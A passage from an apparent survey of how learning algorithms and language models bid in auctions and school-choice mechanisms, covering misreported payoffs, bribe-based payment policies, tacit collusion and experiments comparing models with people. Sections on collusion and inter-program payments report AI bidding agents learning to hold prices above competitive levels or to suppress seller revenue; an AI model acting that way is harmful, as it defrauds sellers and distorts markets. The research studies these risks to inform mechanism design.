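Bottom is better for Ann whatever Bob plays. Bob prefers left if she plays bottom and right if she plays top. If both users are truthful, Ann's program learns to play bottom, Bob's learns to play left, and Ann gets a payoff of 2.

Suppose she tells her program that the top-left outcome is worth 5 to her instead of 1. Her program now plays top half the time, and Bob's responds by playing left only a quarter of the time. Her true average payoff rises to 3. Playing top lowers her payoff by 1 each time, but she gains more than that because it makes Bob's program play right more often. Larger exaggerations bring her payoff closer to 3.5.

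Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in any two-player game where a player has a strictly dominant strategy but could do better by publicly committing to a different action first, provided users can misreport enough of their payoffs. The programs don't choose actions to influence each other, but a user who understands how they learn can misreport payoffs to influence the other user's program.

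### Auctions that keep losers learning

Aggarwal and colleagues show that the problem with second-price auctions also occurs in any truthful auction without randomness in which the winner makes a profit. If both programs use multiplicative weights and the loser's learning rate is no higher than the winner's, the loser generally ends up bidding below its value on average. In many such auctions, including the second-price auction, a loser that learns much faster becomes truthful because it learns enough before the winner stops making low bids. But an auctioneer usually can't choose the bidders' learning rates.

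The auctioneer can choose an auction with a little randomness, which makes truthful bidding strictly better than every other bid. In the *staircase auction*, values and bids lie between 0 and 1. The auctioneer picks one of two bidders by a coin toss and gives that bidder the item with probability equal to their bid. To make truthful bidding optimal, she charges the chosen bidder what they would pay on average if she offered them the item at a random price between 0 and 1.

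A bidder with value v who bids b therefore expects to earn about vb/2 − b²/4. If the value is 0.5, a bid of 0.5 earns 0.0625, a bid of 0.4 earns 0.06 and a bid of 0.3 earns 0.0525. These figures don't depend on the rival's bid, so a low-value bidder gets evidence in favour of truthful bidding in every round, even against a rival who would always win a second-price auction.

Selling this way every time would be wasteful, because the item often goes to the wrong bidder or to nobody. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mixing a small share of such an auction into any truthful auction is enough for mean-based programs to learn to bid truthfully. As the number of auctions grows, both this share and the most a user could gain by misreporting to her program can shrink towards zero. With these bidders, the mixture can also earn more than a second-price auction with the best minimum price, which earns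 the most of any auction when bidders are rational and their values come from the same well-behaved distribution.

The auctioneer can do better still by using the staircase auction for an opening period and then switching to a second-price auction. By the time of the switch, the losing program's weights favour the truthful bid, and they barely change afterwards. With common learning rates, the seller's loss over T auctions, compared with truthful second-price bidding, grows roughly as T^(3/4) if one auction format is used throughout and roughly as √T if there is one switch. For a million auctions, ignoring constants, these are about 32,000 and 1,000. The auctioneer must fix the time of the switch in advance, because bidders might otherwise bid to influence it.

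### Paying a rival's program to bid zero

The programs may also be able to pay one another. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let each user set a payment policy that fixes what her program pays the others after each possible combination of bids.

Suppose Ann values the item at 1 and Bob at 0.5, and their programs bid for them in repeated second-price auctions. Ann's policy pays Bob's program 0.01 whenever her program bids 1 and his bids 0. If her program bids anything other than 1, it must pay his a very large sum, so it learns always to bid 1. Bob's program cannot profit by outbidding it, and of its losing bids only 0 earns the 0.01 payment, so it learns to bid 0. Ann then wins the item at a price of 0 and, after the payment to Bob's program, earns 0.99 per auction, compared with 0.5 if both bid truthfully.

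Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this works with any regret-minimising programs and any number of bidders, as long as the top two values differ. If nobody else pays, some bidder always gains by starting to pay. They also find an approximate equilibrium in which the seller's revenue falls to zero. The bribe can be tiny because a losing bidder gives up nothing by bidding zero. A staircase auction would make the bribe more expensive, since Bob would give up a profit of 0.0625, but mixing in only a small share of staircase auctions would offer little protection.

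First-price auctions are also vulnerable when the programs are mean-based. With the same two values, Ann does best by paying Bob 0.25 whenever his program bids zero. She then earns about 0.56 per auction and Bob earns 0.25, whereas without payments she earns about 0.5 and he earns about 0. The seller still gets some revenue, but less than without the payments.

### Collusion without payments or instructions

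Programs may also keep prices favourable to themselves without paying one another, even when they have low regret. In an example from Kolumbus and Nisan, two bidders in repeated first-price auctions each value the item at 1. They always bid the same amount as each other, choosing 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often, and each earns about 0.27 per auction. No fixed bid would have earned either of them more, yet the seller gets only 0.46 on average instead of nearly 1.

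*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) identifies a broad class of algorithms that do not collude when two sellers compete on price. A *domination-avoiding* algorithm almost never takes an action if some other action would have done strictly better in nearly every past round. Multiplicative weights is one example. When all participants use such algorithms, they eventually almost never take actions that do not survive repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions. In the paper's pricing model, prices therefore end up close to the competitive level.

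Their theorem implies that domination-avoiding programs will learn to bid truthfully in a staircase auction, provided they learn the expected profit of every bid, because bidding below one's value there is always strictly worse than bidding truthfully. The theorem does not imply this for second-price auctions, where bidding below one's value is often no worse.

*Q-learning*, a common form of reinforcement learning, falls outside this class when it takes the future into account. It estimates the immediate profit from an action plus the later profits the action is likely to bring, so it can learn that undercutting a rival today starts a price war. Nisan and Zerah recount an influential earlier experiment in which Q-learning sellers typically captured about 70% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over competitive sellers. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026),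 bidders trained by reinforcement learning in simulated markets also kept prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, particularly when the network had limited capacity, though neither this setting nor the earlier experiment was a truthful auction.

Learning programs may be less likely to settle on low bids in auctions that reward truthful bidding. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) reports that Q-learning bidders drifted to low bids in first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions, where truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. If two bidders both bid low in a second-price auction, any higher bid is immediately profitable, so a program that experiments is likely to find one. In a first-price auction, a higher bid is profitable only if it is slightly higher.

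More varied simulations are less reassuring. The 2026 revision of *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) reports 1,024 trials in which two or four Q-learning bidders each valued the item at 1, so truthful bidding in a second-price auction would have brought in about 1. Average revenue at the end of training was 0.813 in second-price auctions and 0.819 in first-price ones, and revenue in individual trials ranged from about 0.3 to 1. Revenue was about 0.17 higher with four bidders than with two, and about 0.09 lower when the programs valued future profits highly than when they ignored them.

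That last effect fits the idea that foresight helps bidders collude, but Rawat doesn't test for collusion, and programs can also get stuck at low bids because they experiment too little. Second-price auctions earned more revenue than first-price auctions when the bidders were *contextual bandits*, which learn from immediate profits and information about the current auction, but less when the bidders were programs that paced a budget.

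Better feedback could help programs find the dominant strategy. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) shows that independent learning algorithms can come to coordinate with one another and move away from the dominant strategy. It proposes strategy-proof procedures that also tell each program what its other possible reports would have earned. This requires revealing something about the other participants' reports, and according to the paper, revealing everything could make collusion easier. A designer of repeated auctions therefore faces a conflict over disclosure similar to the earlier one, because results that help a short-sighted program learn to report truthfully can also help a far-sighted one reward or punish its rivals.

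### One-off reports and changing values

The convergence theorems describe particular kinds of algorithm after very many repetitions. Most of the auction results also assume that each user's value stays the same and that a program learns what every possible bid would have earned. The assumption of fixed values matters a great deal. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Zhe Feng and colleagues that regret-minimising programs learn to bid truthfully in second-price auctions if their values are redrawn for each auction. When values are redrawn, a program that usually loses sometimes has the higher value, and its rival's bids vary enough for it to learn that truthful bidding is best.

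The theorems don't predict what a pretrained language model will do in an auction it faces only once. The model has no earlier results from that auction to learn from, and a learner can have low regret over a million rounds even if it reports badly in the first. The model's report depends on what it learned elsewhere and on how it interprets the rules, so researchers have to test its behaviour directly.

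## How people and language models report in sealed and staged procedures

When truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, nobody can gain by lying, so a lie that leaves the participant worse off is a mistake. When it isn't dominant, a lie may be a sensible response to how the others behave. So the share of truthful reports in an experiment is hard to interpret without knowing what participants could see and how others could respond.

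### People in sealed and clock auctions

Li's 2017 experiment compared sealed second-price auctions with ascending clock auctions in which bidders saw their rivals drop out. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in both. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *Obviousness around the clock*, repeated the comparison and added three formats between these two. The approximate rates below come from *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, in which Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected published results on people to compare them with language models.

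| Experiment | Truthful bids, sealed | Bids above value, sealed | Truthful bids, clock | Bids above value, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 50% | 40% | 67% | 18% |
| Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch | 44% | 40% | 83% | 12% |

Most mistakes in the sealed auctions were bids above the bidder's value. Experience may do little to correct them, because an overbid loses money only when the highest rival bid falls between the bidder's value and her bid.

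The clock auction differs from the sealed one in several ways at once, and the extra formats separate these differences. In one extra format, people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock rise until the bids settled the auction. This is still a sealed auction, since nobody could act after bidding. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) uses the results to work out how much each feature contributed to the improvement.

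| Feature added | Share of the gap between sealed and clock auctions that it removes |
|---|---|
| People watch a clock after submitting a sealed bid | About half |
| People bid live on the clock | 12%, not statistically significant |
| People see when their rivals leave | Almost 40% |

This fits poorly with the theory of obvious dominance, which predicts that live bidding accounts for the difference because only live bidding lets a bidder see that staying is safe without working through cases. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that their results offer the theory "rather limited support".

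Zhang suggests that a displayed clock helps because it draws attention to small changes in a bid. Suppose bids must be whole dollars, a tie means no sale, and a bidder values the item at $3.50. Her best bid is $4. To see that $4 is better than $7, she has to consider rival bids of $4, $5 and $6, but to see that it is better than $5, she only has to consider a rival bid of $4, where bidding $5 would win and lose her 50 cents. She could start from any other bid and reach $4 one dollar at a time, with each step improving her bid and requiring her to consider only one rival bid. A rising clock draws her attention to these comparisons even if she has already bid. But people may instead have learned from watching the clock in earlier rounds, an explanation Zhang also discusses.

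Seeing rivals leave helped too, and this disclosure is harmless because leaving is final.

### Disclosures that break dominance and still help

In some experiments, people reported more truthfully when they were shown information that stopped truthful reporting from being a dominant strategy. The clearest figures come from a 2009 study by John Kagel and Dan Levin, which Nagel and Saitto discuss. The study compared three ways to sell two identical items: a sealed auction with VCG payments and two versions of Ausubel's rising-price auction, one that hid drop-outs and one that showed them. The table covers the first 12 auctions and the item each bidder valued more.

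| Format | Is truthful bidding dominant? | Truthful bids |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Yes | 18% |
| Rising price, drop-outs hidden | Yes | 43% |
| Rising price, drop-outs shown | No, only an ex-post equilibrium | 83% |

The results were similar for the other item, although the gap narrowed a little as bidders gained experience. So the format with the weakest guarantee produced by far the most truthful bids. This is consistent with the theory, because a dominant strategy must also hold up against hostile plans that real bidders may never think of. The study's rates measure only how often people were truthful, so they don't show how a truthful bidder would have done against a rival determined to exploit her.

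School choice experiments suggest the same. In student-proposing deferred acceptance, schools provisionally hold their best applicants, and rejected students apply elsewhere. Suppose there are three schools, x, y and z, with one place each. Ann and Bob like x best, and Cara likes y best. School x prefers Bob to Ann, and y prefers Ann to Cara. Ann applies to x, which rejects her. She then applies to her second choice, y, which drops Cara to make room for her. Applying to x first has not hurt Ann's chances at y.

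Under the Boston mechanism, which makes places final in every round, Cara would already have taken y, and Ann would end up at z. Ann would have done better to rank y first. Truthful ranking is a dominant strategy for students under deferred acceptance because a rejection never harms their chances at the next school.

Even so, people often misreport under deferred acceptance. Zhu and colleagues cite Alex Rees-Jones's finding that some applicants in the American residency match submit rankings that conflict with their preferences, despite the high stakes. According to Nagel and Saitto, experiments by Flip Klijn and co-authors (2019) and by Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov (2020) found more truthful behaviour when students applied to one school at a time and saw their provisional place after each round. Truthful reporting is only an ex-post equilibrium in that version. Hakimov and Madhav Raghavan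 (2022) also found more truthful behaviour, both for deferred acceptance and for top trading cycles.

Nagel and Saitto point out that disclosure may not be the only reason for these improvements. Some versions also tell students the priority they currently need for a place at each school. If students may apply only where they qualify, they have fewer ways to make a mistake, which could explain part of the improvement.

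Disclosure can also give people good reason to depart from the predicted behaviour. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes how to split a dollar and the second can reject the proposal. In the *dictator game*, the second player has no say. A selfish first player should demand everything in the dictator game, whatever the second player wants, and theory predicts the same demand in the ultimatum game if the second player accepts every offer. Nagel and Saitto cite a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues as evidence that the prediction is much less accurate in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. A proposer who offers more in the ultimatum game may understand it well, because people turn down low offers.

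### Language models in sealed and clock auctions

Zhu and colleagues tested four language models in one-off auctions with three bidders, where each bidder's value was a whole-dollar amount from $0 to $49. In the sealed version, each model read the rules and its value, wrote a short plan and submitted a bid. In the clock version, each model decided at each price whether to stay or leave, without being told when others left.

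| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed | Average bid minus value, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

Across the four models, the average shortfall fell from about $2.70 to about $0.50. The clock did not show when rivals dropped out, so the models improved without any information about their rivals.

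The written plans help explain the low sealed bids. The most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin. This is a mistake in a second-price auction, where the winner's bid doesn't set the price she pays, though it makes sense in an auction where she pays her own bid. GPT-4o wrote much the same plans and made much the same bids in a third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid.

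| Winner pays | GPT-4o's average bid, as a share of value | Equilibrium bid with three bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Her own bid | 82% | 67% |
| The second-highest bid | 88% | 100% |
| The third-highest bid | 88% | 200% |

GPT-4o was therefore not responding much to the rule. When a model's plan named an amount, its bid almost always matched it, so mistakes usually came from the choice of plan.

### Which prompts helped

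Zhu and colleagues also tested different instructions in the same sealed auction. With nothing added to the instructions, bids were on average about $3.20 above or below value.

| Added to the instructions | Change in average error |
|---|---|
| A description of what happens if the bidder wins and if it loses | −$1.91 |
| A statement that the bid decides whether the bidder wins, not what it pays | −$1.25 |
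| A request to consider the worst case for each bid | −$0.17, not statistically significant |
| A request to consider what the other bidders will do | +$0.76 |
| An instruction to be averse to risk | +$1.51 |

The models did better when the instructions gave them the key fact about the auction than when they had to reason further. The evidence for the first two rows is moderately strong. Both effects are statistically significant as planned comparisons but narrowly miss the usual threshold after correction for all twenty changes that Zhu and colleagues tried.

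Bidders don't need to think about their opponents when truthful bidding is dominant, and in this experiment doing so gave the models more reasons to bid low. One prompt about opponents instead reduced the average error by about a dollar. It told the models that all the bidders were rational and asked whether there was a strategy they would all settle on. These results don't justify discouraging thinking about opponents in general, because it could be essential in an auction without a dominant strategy.

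The models' plans were a poor guide to whether a prompt had improved their bids. When told that a bid would decide only whether they won, the models bid better, but none of their 600 plans repeated the point. When asked to consider the worst case, they mentioned worst cases in 43% of plans, up from 2%, but their bids barely changed.

### More capable models

The four models in the main experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and three of them were small or inexpensive even then. Zhu and colleagues chose all four because they still made enough mistakes to study. The models' errors are little evidence of how the best systems of late 2026 behave.

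Zhu and colleagues also ran the sealed auction with four newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The models' average error under the standard instructions was $0.03. More than half of GPT-5's plans contained a formal argument that truthful bidding is dominant, compared with about 1% or less of each older model's plans. These four are no longer among the strongest models either, but their results show that newer models can readily find the dominant strategy in a familiar auction.

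Unfamiliar wording could still mislead some models. One version of the instructions described the same auction without the words "second-highest bid". It defined a bidder's "price to win" as the highest bid by anyone else, and said that bidders would pay this price if they bid more than it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid truthfully, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24.

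Claude Sonnet 5 had often misidentified the auction's payment rule. In 145 plans, most of them written in response to this wording, it correctly derived the equilibrium for an auction where the winner pays her own bid. With three bidders, that means bidding two thirds of one's value, so a bidder with a value of 30 would bid 20. Anyone deploying a model as a bidder would therefore need to test it with the exact instructions it will receive.

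### Rankings and yes-or-no questions in school choice

Zhu and colleagues also had the four older models act as students in deferred acceptance, with four students and four schools that each had one place. In the sealed version, they gave each model its true preferences, and it submitted a full ranking. The instructions also listed the schools that most applicants seemed to favour. This information shouldn't affect the ranking of a student who understands that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

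In the staged version, students were asked one at a time whether a particular school was their favourite among those left. A student who said yes got the place immediately. Truthful answers were obviously dominant in this version because the schools' priorities had a special structure. Deferred acceptance can't be given this property for all priorities.

For the sealed version, Zhu and colleagues measured the share of school pairs that a ranking put in the wrong order. This measure can miss errors in the staged version, where it gave an error rate of zero. If a student's favourite is y and it wrongly says yes to w, it gets w and leaves, so its record contains only one school and there is no pair to put in the wrong order. Zhu and colleagues therefore also counted wrong answers in the staged version, leaving out choices with only one option.

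| Model | School pairs in the wrong order, sealed | Wrong answers, staged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.8% | 16 of 194 (8.2%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.6% | 0 of 179 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 0 of 188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.6% | 3 of 210 (1.4%) |

The two columns measure different things, so they can't show how much the staged version reduced errors. But they do show that an obviously dominant strategy doesn't guarantee truthful answers. In 13 of its 16 mistakes, Claude 3.5 Haiku turned down its most preferred school.

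Changing the instructions had a larger effect, and this effect is easier to interpret because the models still submitted full rankings. The average error in the sealed version was 4.2%. It fell to 0.2% when the instructions explained that a rejection only sends a student to the next choice. It rose to 7.8% when they asked the model to think one rejection ahead, and to 9.1% when they asked what other students expected it to do. Gemma's error rose from 2.6% to 14.3% with that last instruction.

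### Comparing models with people

Shah and colleagues ran five language models in auctions based on published experiments with people. Each auction had three bidders, all copies of the same model. Their 2026 revision reports the average error as a percentage of the average bid that theory recommends. The figures for people are reconstructed from published summaries, so small differences mean little.

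| Bidders | Sealed second-price | Clock, exits hidden | Clock, exits shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.3% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.6% | Too few bids | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | 1.3% | Too few bids |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.4% | No bids | No bids |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.1% | Too few bids | Too few bids |

Like people, the three models in the middle of the range, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better with a clock wherever there were enough bids to judge. GPT-5 mini has no clock results because it stated the dominant strategy instead of going through the procedure price by price.

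GPT-4o was already close to truthful in clock auctions that hid other bidders' exits, and showing the exits made no visible difference. For people, this information accounted for a large part of the improvement. The models also made different mistakes from people. In an experiment Kagel and Levin published in 1993, 67% of people's bids in sealed second-price auctions were above value and only 6% were below. In a similar auction, when GPT-4o's bid missed its value by more than 2%, the bid was too low 81% of the time.

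Merely describing a sealed auction as a clock auction had mixed effects. Shah and colleagues told the models to treat their bid as the price at which they would automatically leave a simulated clock auction. GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. Claude's error fell because it stopped making large overbids, but it then bid slightly too low almost every time, and the share of its bids within 2% of its value dropped from 28% to 7%.

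GPT-4o didn't learn from experience either, at least over 15 rounds. Shah and colleagues ran 15 sealed second-price auctions in a row and showed the model all the bids and its own profits from earlier rounds. Its average error was 13% in the first five rounds and 14% in the last five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A regret-minimising bidder would have adjusted its bids in response to these results. GPT-4o also bid too low in one-off auctions, so trying to influence rivals in later rounds can't be the only reason for its low bids.

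A model that bid well with private values could still bid badly when bidders had to learn from one another. In Shah and colleagues' *common-value* auctions, the item was worth the same to everyone, but each bidder had only a noisy estimate of its worth. The highest estimate is usually too high, so a bidder who doesn't allow for this tends to overpay when they win, which is known as the winner's curse. GPT-5 mini's error in second-price auctions was 0.2% when values were private and independent but 14.8% when the value was common. In common-value auctions with seven bidders, GPT-4o lost an average of 2.83 per win in the second-price format and 5.55 per win when the winner paid its own bid.

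### Late bidding

Bidders on eBay often wait until the last moments of an auction, which can make sense when rivals raise their bids after being outbid. Suppose Carl values a camera at 90. Dora values it at 60, but she bids 40 and raises her bid only if she is outbid. If Carl bids 90 early, Dora goes up to 60 and he pays about 60. If he waits until the last moment, she has no time to respond and he pays about 40. Waiting gains him nothing against a rival who bids her full value at once.

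An extension rule removes this advantage, because a late bid extends the auction and gives rivals more time to respond. Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels found much less late bidding in Amazon's early auctions, which had such a rule, than in eBay's auctions, which close at a fixed time.

Shah and colleagues simulated both rules with three GPT-4o bidders and ten bidding periods. Each bidder could set a maximum bid and raise it later, and could see how the price had changed. In the last period, the bidders all acted at the same time. Under the extension rule, the auction continued for another period if a late bid changed the leader. Shah and colleagues recorded when each auction's winner last raised its maximum.

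| Closing rule | Auctions decided in the last scheduled period | Median period of the decisive bid |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed close | 19 of 30 (63%) | 10 |
| Extension | 2 of 30 (7%) | 5.5 |

Only the closing rule differed, so GPT-4o clearly responded to it, and in the same direction as people. The reason is less clear. The model may have bid late to keep its rivals from reacting, or it may have associated auctions like eBay's with late bidding because of its training data. The timing also doesn't show whether the winner's final maximum was truthful. But late bidding here is not evidence that the model missed a dominant strategy, because none existed.

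### What the models could see of their rivals

Only some of these experiments let a model observe what others had done.

| Procedure | What a model could see before acting | Is truthful reporting dominant? |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed auctions and school rankings | Nothing about others' actual reports | Yes, with private values |
| Clock with exits hidden | That the auction was still running | Yes |
| Clock with exits shown | How many rivals had left at earlier prices | Yes |
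| Yes-or-no questions about schools | Which schools were still available | Yes |
| Repeated sealed auctions | All bids in earlier rounds | In each auction alone, but not across the series |
| eBay-style auction | How the price had changed | No |

In the first four rows, truthful reporting is the best choice even against a hostile rival, so these experiments test whether a model can recognise a dominant strategy. In the last two, a rival could use what it saw to reward or punish a report, but neither Zhu and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues set up a rival to do this deliberately. The models faced other bidders or students with ordinary instructions, and in Shah and colleagues' auctions the other bidders were copies of the same model.

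The serial second-price auction would be a simple test. The model would bid first, knowing that its rivals plan to punish a truthful bid of 10 and reward a bid of 11. If it still bid 10, it would count as truthful by the usual measure, but it would have applied sealed-auction logic where that logic no longer holds.
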